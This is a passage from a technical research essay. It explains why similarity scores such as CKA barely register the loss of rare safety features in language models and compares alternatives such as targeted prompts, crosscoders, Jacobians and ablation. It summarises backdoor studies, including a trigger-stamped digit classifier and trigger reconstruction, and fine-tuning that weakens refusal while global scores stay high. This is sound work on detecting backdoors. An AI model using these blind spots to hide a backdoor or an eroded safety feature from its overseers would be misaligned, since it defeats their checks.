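The 1 per cent fall in CCA depends on the feature having a direction to itself. In a network in superposition, other features cause activity along almost every direction. Suppose that the background still has a total variance of 1 but fills all 4,096 dimensions equally. Along the rare feature's direction, the first model now has a variance of $1/4{,}096 + \lambda$, and the second has $1/4{,}096$. The background part is the same in both, so the squared correlation along this direction is

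$$\rho^2 = \frac{1/4{,}096}{1/4{,}096+\lambda} = \frac{1}{1+4{,}096\lambda} \approx 0.9993.$$

The other 4,095 correlations are exactly 1, so the mean squared correlation over all 4,096 falls by about $\lambda$, or $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$. Whitening stretches both the feature and the interference along the direction, and the interference makes up more than 99.9 per cent of the variance there.

| Measure | Fall when the feature has its own direction | Fall when the background fills every direction |
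|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | $1.3 \times 10^{-12}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Normalized Bures similarity | $8 \times 10^{-8}$ | $8 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Mean squared CCA | 0 or 1%, depending on the convention | $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$ |

CKA is more sensitive to a rare feature in superposition because the feature adds variance to a direction that already has some. Squaring the sum produces a cross term, $2\lambda/4{,}096$, which is much larger than $\lambda^2$. When the background has equal variance in every direction, weighting by variance makes no difference, so CKA and CCA agree. Bures similarity gives the same result with or without superposition because it depends only on how much variance the feature adds to the total.

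The equal background is a favourable case for CKA. If one direction held 99.9 per cent of the variance, as happens in Qwen-2.5-7B because of massive activations, CKA would fall by only about $5 \times 10^{-14}$.

Some rare features in real networks might lie in less noisy directions, which would make CCA more sensitive to them. Even then, a single feature can lower the average correlation by at most 1/4,096, or 0.024 per cent, because it changes only one of the 4,096 correlations. CCA also gives the same weight to every direction that contains only noise.

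### What a sample contains

These calculations assume that the variances are known exactly. In practice, researchers estimate them from a sample of text. If a feature fires on one token in 100,000, the chance that it fires at all in 10,000 tokens is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-5})^{10{,}000} \approx 9.5\%.$$

In the other nine out of ten samples, both tables of activations are the same as they would be if neither model had the feature, so no choice of weights can reveal any difference in that feature. A sample needs about 300,000 tokens to have a 95 per cent chance of including even one firing.

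If the feature does fire once in a sample of 10,000 tokens, the sample overstates its variance tenfold. If the feature has its own direction, CKA then falls by about $1.2 \times 10^{-10}$, which is still far too little to notice.

Another reason CCA needs many tokens is that it is unaffected by stretching the clouds. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure with this property breaks down when there are at least as many dimensions as inputs, because stretching can then make any two representations match. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, CCA is therefore meaningless on a few thousand tokens and needs many more than 4,096 to be reliable.

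In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator. They instead bound the error in estimating a close relative of CKA from a sample, the squared distance between the two models' lists of dot products. When the two representations are the same, the upper bound on the typical error is proportional to $1/M + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y$, where $M$ is the number of inputs and $N_X$ and $N_Y$ are the numbers of neurons sampled from each system. With 10,000 inputs, the first term alone is $10^{-4}$. The actual error may be smaller, especially for language models, where researchers can read every neuron, but the bound is too large to guarantee that a difference of $10^{-7}$ can be detected.

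Finding the feature's direction from the variances would be even harder. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, describe a threshold below which a weak component becomes unrecoverable: the estimated component points in an essentially random direction. They apply it to recordings of too few neurons, but the same threshold applies when tokens are scarce. For a background that fills 4,096 dimensions equally, the sample must contain more than

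$$\frac{4{,}096}{(4{,}096\,\lambda)^2} \approx 10^{10}$$

tokens before any principal component even begins to align with the rare feature.

Yet a later layer can detect the same feature with a simple threshold, as calculated earlier. All four measures use only variances and covariances, which average over all tokens, whereas a threshold is applied to each token separately.

### Deleting principal components

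Several earlier studies tested these measures on real networks. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) took activations from BERT, a language model released in 2018, and deleted their principal components one at a time, starting with the smallest. They measured the distance between each reduced representation and the original, and counted how many components they had to delete before it exceeded the distance between two BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. They also trained classifiers to recognize a sentence's sentiment from the remaining components.

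| Measure | Components deleted before the change exceeds the baseline | Sentiment accuracy by then (originally 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy, so the representation had lost more than half of its useful information about sentiment by the time CKA showed a clear difference. Projection-weighted CCA is a compromise that gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the activations.

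The experiment did not target rare features, but its result is relevant to them. A feature with a random direction is spread evenly over the components on average, so deleting 97 per cent of the components would remove about 97 per cent of the feature. CKA would still rate the damaged representation as no more different from the original than a representation from another training run.

Some researchers consider this behaviour desirable. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeated the test on an image classifier, where CKA's threshold was 99 per cent, and argued that a good measure should respond to the removal of high-variance components but not low-variance ones. That is reasonable if small components are mostly noise. Ding and colleagues found a related drawback in CCA's sensitivity. Projection-weighted CCA gave a greater distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models than between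 the seventh layer and any other layer of one model.

They then checked how well each measure tracked differences in accuracy. CKA did best when the representations came from different layers, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.91 on two tasks. It did worst when the representations differed in how many components remained, with a correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.87 for projection-weighted CCA.

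Another of their tests, closer to the safety question, used 100 BERT models that performed similarly on ordinary sentences but very differently on deliberately misleading ones. Distances calculated only from ordinary sentences correlated at 0.46 to 0.57 with the differences in accuracy on the misleading ones, and CKA was again the weakest measure. So activations on ordinary text can contain some evidence about behaviour on unusual inputs. The evidence was unreliable, though, because no measure's correlation exceeded 0.25 on two other stress tests.

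### High scores without the relevant information

Cloos and colleagues started with random numbers and adjusted them step by step to make them more similar to recordings from monkeys' brains. At each stage, they tested whether a classifier could read the variables of the monkeys' task from the artificial data. In one task, the monkeys had to judge either the colour or the movement of a field of dots, depending on a cue.

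For one set of recordings from this kind of task, the artificial data reached a CKA score near 1 without encoding the cue as well as the recordings did. CKA depended mostly on the largest components, and the data matched the smaller ones only at very high scores. With angular Procrustes, the data matched the smaller components much earlier. In the same recordings, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but not the reverse.

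For a second set of recordings, the score at which the artificial data contained most of the information about the cue ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. With angular Procrustes alone, it was about 0.5 for one set and 0.8 for the other. A similarity of 0.9 between two models is therefore hard to interpret without a reference point for the same measure and data. This experiment supports the premise about variance weighting but does not test rarity, because the cue had only two possible values and was not rare.

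*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) points out that as the first component's share of the variance approaches 1 in both representations, CKA approaches the squared correlation between the projections onto the two first components. In the large image classifiers studied, a small group of images produced this dominant component. What those images had in common varied between training runs, with blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another. Leaving out the 10 per cent of images with the most influence removed a striking pattern of similarity between layers, and in one network leaving out 1 per cent was enough.

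Rare inputs can therefore dominate CKA if their activations are large enough. If two language models each had 99.9 per cent of their variance along a single direction, and the tokens' projections onto those directions correlated perfectly between the models, CKA would be at least 0.999999 even if their activations were otherwise unrelated. If the share were 96.7 per cent, as measured in Llama-3.1-8B, CKA would be at least 0.998.

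*Geometric Stability* (2026) gives a less extreme example, using artificial data whose components shrink in size as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The first component has about 61 per cent of the variance. Removing only that component reduced CKA to 0.273. By the formula above, keeping only that component would leave CKA at about 0.96.

### Recent tests on language models

No published experiment appears to have removed a single rare feature from a language model and recalculated these scores. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test related claims, and others show how researchers use CKA in practice.

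*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), for example, takes a CKA of 1 to mean that fine-tuning did not change a layer's representation. In the first worked case, the score would still round to 1 at eleven decimal places after the model had lost the feature. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) more cautiously treats a high score as evidence that two models organize the tested tokens similarly, and notes that CKA does not identify which features they share.

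Some researchers try to limit the influence of extreme values. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) removes the five dimensions with the most variance before it calculates CKA. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) leaves out the first token, because including it gave even random pairs of words a cosine similarity of about 1. These precautions stop a few values from determining the score. They cannot make the score sensitive to a rare feature, because CKA barely changes in the worked cases even though they contain no extreme values.

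Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, examined which components account for changes in CKA in chat models. They compared each layer with its neighbours, using only the last token of each prompt. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the first component hardly changed from layer to layer. Agreement between neighbouring layers' top three components rose and fell with CKA, with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.95 on four of five datasets and 0.41 on the fifth. This pattern disappeared when they included the top ten components. Changes in CKA thus mostly reflected the second and third components, in a model with thousands of dimensions.

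Those few components were still informative. The layers where CKA changed most were also the ones that fine-tuning altered most, with rank correlations between −0.51 and −0.97 across five chat models. Variance-weighted scores can be useful for questions about how a model is organized overall, even if they provide no information about a rare feature.

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that low-variance directions matter in language models. The researchers gave 21 models the same 1,012 sentences in ten languages and measured how similarly each model represented different languages. They compared these scores with transfer, a model's performance in other languages after fine-tuning only on English. CKA ranged only from 0.58 to 0.73, and its rank correlation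 with transfer was 0.14. The correlation was 0.90 for a measure based on whether a token's nearest neighbours come from other languages.

In many of these models, two principal components held 98 per cent of the variance at some layers, so they would dominate a variance-weighted score. A classifier using only those components identified a token's language no better than chance, while one using the remaining directions, which held about 2 per cent of the variance, was right 96 to 99 per cent of the time.

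However, language was not a rare feature in this dataset, because each language supplied a tenth of the sentences. Concentrated variance also doesn't fully explain CKA's failure. Holmström and colleagues suggest that CKA is too high because all activations point in roughly the same direction, but linear CKA subtracts the average activation, which removes any shift they share. CKA also failed to distinguish models whose variance was less concentrated. XGLM-4.5B, which needs 1,702 components to explain 98 per cent of the variance, and BLOOM-560M, which needs 20, both scored 0.66, although XGLM transferred much better.

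Their procedure would probably also have missed a rare feature. If the sentences averaged 25 tokens, each language supplied about 25,000 tokens, and a feature that fires on one token in 100,000 would have had a 22 per cent chance of appearing in a given language's sample. CKA then used activations averaged over each sentence. In a 25-token sentence, this would reduce a single firing to a twenty-fifth of its strength but preserve the full strength of a signal present on every token.

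Measures based on distances between inputs have a similar weakness. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared 16 models using *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which ranks the distances between all pairs of inputs in each model and correlates the rankings. On web text, the average correlation was about 0.53. Restricting the comparison to the nearest 0.5 per cent of each input's neighbours lowered it to about 0.10. Part of this fall may occur because distances between close neighbours vary less, which tends to lower the correlation. Even so, models can arrange their inputs similarly overall and still differ considerably in the details.

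A measure that concentrates on nearest neighbours can still miss a rare feature. Suppose the feature in the worked example fires on one token out of 10,000. It affects only the 0.02 per cent of pairs that include this token, and increases their squared distances by about 0.8 per cent. Because it adds nearly the same amount to each squared distance, the token keeps almost exactly the same nearest neighbours. The feature could bring tokens closer together only if it fired on at least two of them.

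## Comparing models so that rare safety features count

A variance-weighted score hardly changes when a rare feature disappears. It may still be useful for other purposes, but it is poor evidence that two models share a particular safety feature. To test whether they do, researchers can choose inputs on which the feature fires, compare recovered latents, weight directions by their effect on the output, or intervene on the feature in both models. Each method can fail, usually for a different reason.

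### The case for variance weighting

Directions with little variance often contain mostly noise, and most have no known effect on behaviour. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) argues that projection-weighted CCA is a more faithful measure because it gives these noisy components less weight. Two copies of a model trained identically except for their random starting weights will differ in many small ways, and a measure that counted every difference equally would make them look unrelated.

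Replacing CKA with another general-purpose measure would not clearly help. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a benchmark called ReSi, which tested how well more than 20 measures tracked differences in models' accuracy and outputs. No measure was consistently the best.

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives a theoretical argument that the choice of measure matters less than it seems. It proves that if a linear map plus a constant shift turns one network's activations exactly into another's at two adjacent layers, the individual neurons the task relies on must match too, apart from their scale. The share of matching neurons is at least $m/d$, where $d$ is the width of the layer and $m$ is the smallest number of task-relevant neurons with which a network of that design can solve the task. If a task needs 900 of a layer's 1,000 neurons, at least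 90 per cent of the layer's neurons match. Compact networks that solve hard tasks and match exactly under a loose, linear comparison will therefore also mostly match neuron by neuron.

However, the theorem requires the map to work on every input in the task, which is a much stricter condition than a high CKA score. It also covers only neurons that the task uses. With rectifiers, this means some inputs in the task must switch the neuron on and others must switch it off. The theorem therefore does not apply to a neuron that responds only to weapon requests if no input contains one.

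Liu and colleagues do not consider linear measures flawed, because such measures serve a specific purpose, which is to compare how similar two systems' activity is overall. This comparison is reasonable when choosing which layers to merge, for example, or when studying how training changes a network.

### What a global score cannot support

A fine-tuned chat model's activations can have a CKA of 0.999 with the original's even if the model has lost its feature for harmful requests, because losing that feature barely changes the score. A developer therefore cannot conclude from the score that the model still represents harmful requests in the same way.

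Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, give an example with a backdoor. They trained a small network to recognize digits in photographs, then continued training with a black diamond stamped on 10 per cent of the images and those images labelled "9". The network then answered "9" for 96 per cent of images with the diamond, while its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81 per cent.

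They compared copies of the network saved before and after the attack. The table gives the average similarity between copies from the same period minus the average similarity between copies from different periods. A higher number means the measure detects the backdoor more clearly.

| What the measure compares | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |
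| Weights, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, digit 9 only | 0.43 |

Comparing outputs worked well once the images contained the trigger, but an investigator would not normally know the trigger. *Tensor similarity* avoids this problem by calculating from the weights how similar two networks' outputs would be on average over random inputs. It works only for networks built from additions and multiplications, which excludes most current language models. A mechanism that needs a very specific trigger could also have little effect on an average over random inputs.

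Models can also have high CKA while reasoning differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The average CKA between two models was 0.951 on problems where they gave different answers and 0.906 where they gave the same answer. Models were also more similar on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), although the reverse was true in mathematics.

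Similarity depended much more on the layer. Usama and Chang divided each model at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. Two models can therefore encode a question similarly but process it differently, and a score from the early layers alone would not show the difference.

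These scores need a baseline. Models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models, so a high score may come partly from the architecture. Usama and Chang also conclude that models share information about whether their answers are correct but hardly use it, because removing the relevant directions changed only 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of answers. The evidence for this is weaker. A classifier transferred from one model to another was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome, so the directions they removed may have contained little of the information.

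### Choosing inputs on which the feature fires

The simplest remedy is to compare the models on inputs where the feature is active. In the earlier worked example, the rare feature fired on one token in 100,000, and CKA fell by $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$ when one model lacked it. If the feature fires on half the inputs instead, its variance contribution rises to $\lambda \approx 0.004$. With the background spread equally over 4,096 dimensions,

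$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 2\lambda + 4{,}096\,\lambda^2}} \approx 0.967.$$

CKA now falls by 0.033, about 200,000 times as much as before. The measure is the same, and only the inputs have changed.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* to study a side effect of fine-tuning. They trained two chat models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 10,000 harmless examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. After this training, the smaller model fulfilled 20 per cent of 300 harmful test requests, up from 10 per cent, and the larger model fulfilled 25 per cent, up from 13 per cent.

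To find where the models had changed, they compared each layer before and after training on harmful and harmless prompts separately, and calculated

$$r = \frac{\text{CKA distance on harmful prompts}}{\text{CKA distance on harmless prompts}}.$$

A ratio above 1 means that training changed the layer's response to harmful prompts more than its response to harmless ones. In the 3B model, the ratio peaked at 2.27 in layer 23. In the 7B model, it was between 1.25 and 1.50 in layers 15 to 19, and between 0.70 and 0.91 in layers 21 to 27. A single score over all prompts would have combined the changes on harmful and harmless prompts.

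The ratio showed where the models had changed but not what had changed, so Zhu and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier on the activations. The first kind still distinguished harmful from harmless requests 98 per cent of the time after fine-tuning. The second predicted whether the model would refuse, and it worked before fine-tuning but afterwards did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still detected harm but no longer acted on it. That is too strong as a general description, because the 3B model still failed to fulfil about 80 per cent of the harmful requests and the 7B model about 75 per cent. But the classifier results do show that a feature for harmfulness can survive while its connection to behaviour weakens.

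They also measured how far fine-tuning moved the activations along a direction that separates refusals from compliant answers. In the 7B model, the activations moved away from refusal in every selected layer. In the 3B model, which had the higher CKA ratio, they moved toward refusal in some layers and away from it in others, so the average movement was close to zero. We therefore can't tell from a large CKA distance whether a model has become more or less likely to refuse. Penalising movement along this direction during training restored safety in both models, which is better evidence that the direction matters. The original side effect did not appear in Qwen2.5-14B or in the Gemma and Ministral models they tested.

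Using only harmful prompts creates another problem, because a feature that is always on at the same strength adds no variance. If fine-tuning removed such a feature and changed nothing else, CKA on harmful prompts would still be exactly 1. If the feature's strength varied by a tenth between prompts, CKA would fall by only about 0.0002 in the worked example, compared with 0.033 on an equal mix of harmful and harmless prompts.

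Small test sets also inflate the score. If two unrelated models have equal variance in $d$ directions and a comparison uses $n$ prompts, ordinary CKA is roughly

$$\frac{d}{d+n}.$$

With 4,096 directions and 300 prompts, two models with nothing in common would have a CKA score of about 0.93, because each prompt's large dot product with itself dominates the comparison. If the variance were effectively confined to 50 directions, the score would be only about 0.14. Debiased versions of CKA reduce this inflation by excluding the self-comparisons, but they do not remove the random error from a small sample. Xiong and colleagues found that errors in CKA comparisons between different models can shrink more irregularly than their theory predicts for simpler measures. Harmful and harmless prompt sets should at least be the same size.

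All of this assumes that researchers know which inputs activate the feature. *Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) searches for such inputs automatically. In its scenario, a customer orders the same model from two providers, either of whom might have inserted a backdoor. The customer adjusts a patch of pixels to make the two models' internal responses as different as possible, as measured by CKA, and to push the suspect model towards an abnormal output. If only one model has a backdoor, this search can reconstruct a trigger that the customer did not know about.

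Almost any two networks will disagree on some contrived image, so a large difference does not prove that there is a backdoor. Wang and colleagues therefore fine-tune the suspect model and use its response to distinguish a real backdoor from an ordinary adversarial pattern. They report detection accuracy 5.4 per cent above the best earlier methods for supervised models, and 11.9 per cent above for models that generate text from images. But if both providers had inserted the same backdoor, the two models might react to it in the same way. The search also relies on small adjustments to pixels, which are harder to make with words, and a feature for deception may have no compact trigger to find.

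### Comparing recovered latents

Researchers can also train SAEs on both models and compare the latents. Liu and colleagues explain why this could help. For features with equal variance, they show that linear CKA between two models' activations is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a G_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(G_a^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(G_b^2)}}, \qquad G = A^\top A.$$

Here $G_a$ and $G_b$ list how much each model's feature directions overlap with one another. The score depends on how each model arranges these directions, so two models with the same features can score low. If each model places $n$ features along random directions in $m$ dimensions, the score is about $m/(m+n)$, which is 0.12 for 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions.

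The scores can rank pairs of models in the wrong order. In simulations, two models that shared only some of their features could score higher than two models that shared all of them, if the second pair packed its features into fewer dimensions. Recovering the features removed most of this distortion. SAEs trained only on the activations produced latents that agreed much better across models than the activations did, as long as the features were sparse enough to recover.

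The evidence from real networks is less direct. Liu and colleagues compared the image models DINO and CLIP, and in most cases one model's SAE latents predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. However, they had trained the SAEs partly to make this prediction, which may explain some of the advantage.

Comparing latents does not by itself solve the problem of rare features. Liu and colleagues assume that all features have the same variance, so a rare feature in their model counts as much as a common one. In real data, the variances $\lambda_i$ differ. If an SAE recovers independent features perfectly, CKA between the two sets of latents is

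$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{\text{shared}} \lambda_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_{a}\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{b}\lambda_i^2}}.$$

Suppose each of two models has 1,000 features that fire on one token in 100 and 1,000 that fire on one in 100,000, all equally strong. The models share every common feature and none of the rare ones. CKA is then about 0.999999, although the models share only half their features. Dividing each latent by its standard deviation first lowers CKA to 0.5, which matches the fraction of features they share. But rescaling also gives full weight to latents that represent nothing, and the standard deviation of a latent that fires only twice in the sample can't be estimated reliably.

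Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, used *soft matching*, a measure that includes this rescaling. It pairs the units of one model with those of another and averages the correlations between them. Since a correlation ignores scale, a rare latent counts as much as a common one. Superposition lowers the score when the units are neurons. If one network has a neuron for a single feature and another network's closest neuron combines that feature equally with two others, their correlation is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58.

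They first tested this on small networks that compressed 64 known features. Replacing neurons with SAE latents raised the score for networks with 16 or 32 neurons but lowered it for those with 8, perhaps because the smallest networks had learned different features. They then compared pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. Using latents instead of neurons raised the score at both layers tested in a vision transformer. In ResNet50, an older design, it raised the score at a deep layer but lowered it at an intermediate one.

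Errors in the SAEs may explain some of these failures. Longon and colleagues usually got worse results when they used regression to predict one model's latents from the other's than when they did the same with neurons. They suggest that errors from the two SAEs add up.

Neither study tested rare features. In the small networks of Longon and colleagues, every feature was active 10 per cent of the time, and in the image classifiers they deleted any latent that did not fire on the test images. That is a sensible way to remove dead latents, but it would also remove a working latent for something absent from those images. Averaging over all latents can also hide the loss of a rare feature. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, losing one perfect match lowers the average by only 0.006 per cent, so researchers have to check a safety feature's match individually.

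Crosscoders make this easier because they learn one dictionary for both models. Each latent has a separate decoding direction for each model, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compares their lengths:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{tuned}}\rVert}.$$

A value near 1/2 suggests that both models have the feature, a value near 1 that only the base model has it, and a value near 0 that only the fine-tuned model does. This value does not depend directly on how often the latent fires, but the usual penalty on latent strength can make shared features look specific to one model. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) limits how many latents can be active instead of using that penalty.

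A crosscoder may also lack a latent for a rare feature, for the same reason an ordinary SAE may. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares crosscoders with SAEs trained on the difference between the two models' activations on each token. This design could reduce the problem because everything the models have in common cancels. If the differences had only 1 per cent of the original activations' variance, a feature acquired in fine-tuning would account for 100 times as large a share of the variance in the differences as in the activations. However, features that fine-tuning left unchanged also cancel, so this method can reveal changes but cannot confirm that both models have a feature.

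### Weighting directions by their effect

Models can also differ in how later layers use a feature. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, models kept information about harmfulness after fine-tuning but refused less often. Comparing how often a latent fires in each model could miss this change. A measure could instead weight each direction by how strongly it affects the output.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, do this using Jacobians, which are tables of how much each number in a later layer changes when a number in an earlier layer changes. They average these tables over many pieces of text to get one matrix $J$ for each layer. If $u_t$ is the vector that the model uses at the end to score the word $t$, then

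$$v_t = J^\top u_t$$

is the direction at the earlier layer that most increases the score of that word. Each model thus has one direction for each word. Murphy and Brostow calculate the cosine similarity between every pair of these directions within a model, then use a debiased form of CKA to compare the resulting tables between models.

They applied this to 1,456 words in 23 language models. For models from different families, the average score rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 near the end. Using the final word vectors $u_t$ alone gave 0.64, and giving the middle layers random weights reduced the score to 0.57. The higher score for trained models therefore reflects something their layers learned, although more than half of the score remains without that training.

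This method has an advantage for rare features because it gives each word one direction, which does not shrink in proportion to the word's frequency. But one word affects only about 0.14 per cent of the entries in a table for 1,456 words, so the overall score would hardly change if one dangerous concept changed. Researchers would need to compare that concept's entries separately.

Averaging the Jacobian can also hide an effect that depends on context, just as a latent's average effect can hide a large conditional one. Murphy and Brostow mostly calculated $J$ from 256 passages of Wikipedia text (about 33,000 tokens), which rarely contains harmful requests. Averaging over harmful prompts would solve this, but researchers would again need to know which prompts to use.

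Weighting a feature's variance by its effect on the output still gives a result that depends on how often the feature fires. Suppose the output is 100 times as sensitive to the rare feature in the worked example as to an ordinary feature. Variance scales with the square of sensitivity, so the weighting multiplies the rare feature's contribution by 10,000, from $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$ to 0.0016. The feature would still account for less than 1 per cent of the total variation in the output on ordinary text.

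For refusal, one could subtract the score of a typical compliant opening from that of a typical refusal opening, and calculate the gradient of this difference on each harmful prompt. If the gradient points along the refusal direction in one model but not in the other, the models use that direction differently. However, gradients describe only the effects of small changes, and they can be close to zero when a model is already certain to refuse.

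*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* provides evidence that measuring change is a poor substitute for measuring effect. The researchers fine-tuned four small or medium-sized language models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They used attribution to find the connections that mattered most for each task, and confirmed that corrupting these damaged performance much more than corrupting random ones.

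The layers whose attention patterns changed most were often not those with the most important connections, and the size of the change was only weakly correlated with importance. A layer that is important to the task may need little adjustment. The study compared whole layers on ordinary tasks, so it does not show how often this happens to individual safety features, but it gives good reason not to assume that a small change in activations means a small change in behaviour.

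### Intervening on matched features

The most direct test is to change the same feature in both models and compare how their behaviour changes. If ablating a refusal feature makes one model comply and has no effect on the other, the models differ in a way that matters, whatever their similarity score. The test requires a way to match the feature between models.

A base model and its fine-tuned copy usually have similar coordinates, so researchers can start by using the same direction in both. For unrelated models, they need a map between the activation spaces. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation that matched the directions for 6,000 words in one language model to those in another, then applied it to 300 words they had left out. They compared the effects of steering on about 2,500 other words, because steering towards "dog" should raise the score of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor".

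When a word's vector was rotated from one model into another, its effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.78 with the effects of the receiving model's own vector for that word. The best unrestricted linear map gave only slightly higher correlations, 0.78 to 0.85, and a rotation fitted to shuffled words gave no positive correlation. Language models from different families therefore share much of the structure that connects internal directions to words.

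A direction can transfer from one model to another but have only a weak effect. Murphy and Brostow moved directions between language models and image classifiers that had never seen text. The effect had the expected sign in every pair, but the transferred vectors were only 20 to 23 per cent as effective as the receiving model's own. The tests used single words, mostly in models without chat training, so they do not show that refusal or deception would transfer equally well.

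*Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) applies a similar method to safety in models that generate images. The researchers find a safety direction in a language model from pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. They learn a map to the image model using only harmless prompts, then add the transferred direction there. If the added direction reduces unsafe output and leaves harmless output intact, they take this as evidence that the two models share some safety structure.

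Fitting the map on harmless prompts requires no unsafe data from the target model, but it makes a failed transfer hard to interpret. Activations on harmless prompts may hardly vary along the direction that represents danger, so they may not determine where the map should send it. The transferred vector could then do nothing even if the models share the feature. A successful transfer is also limited evidence, as is usual with steering, because the target model might never activate the direction by itself.

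Interventions also have to be comparable in strength. If researchers change one model's activations by 10 per cent of their typical length and another's by 30 per cent, the second model may react more only because the change was larger. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) tests several ways to match the strength of interventions within one model, including giving the changes the same total length, matching their length at each token, and adjusting them until they alter the model's output probabilities by the same amount.

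Matching the overall effect on the output helps show whether an intervention is specific, but it would hide a difference in how strongly two models depend on a feature. To measure that difference, researchers should ablate each feature at its natural strength, as in tests on a single model.

Interventions can also test features that only one model has. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026), for example, uses steering to test latents that a crosscoder assigned only to a model trained to use tools. A similar test of a safety feature would help to show whether the feature is really new in that model or an artefact of the crosscoder.

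### A worked choice for a fine-tuned model

Suppose a company fine-tunes a chat model on mathematics and wants to know whether the new model still refuses requests for help making weapons, and whether it refuses for the same internal reason. The company has full access to both models.

The company could begin with CKA at every layer on ordinary text, since this takes little compute and may reveal a large, unexpected change. It should not treat a high score as evidence about refusal. To compare refusal in the two models, it could write 500 weapon requests and pair each with a harmless question on a similar subject, such as the history of the same weapon. Both models should receive the same prompts in the same format.

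The comparison starts with refusal rates, because the internal comparison is meant to explain them. If the base model refuses 90 per cent of the weapon requests and the new model refuses 80 per cent, the standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points with 500 requests, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With 50 requests, the standard error would be about 7 points, and the result would be unclear. These figures assume that the two models' answers are independent. Using the same requests for both models will usually make the comparison more precise.

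The company could then calculate the refusal direction in the base model and measure the gap between the average readings along it for harmful and harmless prompts in both models. Suppose the gap is 8 in the base model and 3 in the fine-tuned model. The feature may have weakened, or fine-tuning may have moved it to a slightly different direction. Recalculating the direction in the fine-tuned model would help show which happened. If the gap along the new direction is still 8, the feature has probably moved.

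Finally, the company should ablate the direction in each model on requests that it refuses, with random directions of the same size as a control. If the feature has moved, it should use the new direction in the new model. Combining this with the gap gives four main possibilities:

| Gap in the new model | Effect of ablation in the new model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | It still has the feature and relies on it as before |
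| Unchanged | Much smaller | It still has the feature but relies on it less, or has a backup |
| Much smaller | Unchanged | The remaining activity is still enough to affect refusals |
| Much smaller | Much smaller | The feature has weakened, and refusals now depend on something else |

Ablating several related latents together would help test for a backup. Repeating the measurements at several layers would show where the models begin to differ.

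This procedure tests a feature that the company already had in mind. To look for others, the company could train an SAE on the differences between the two models' activations, using ordinary text and a wide range of harmful prompts, and then steer with the latents that seem new. It could also search for inputs on which the models' outputs differ most. Neither search would reliably find a backdoor triggered only by a particular phrase that is missing from all of this text.
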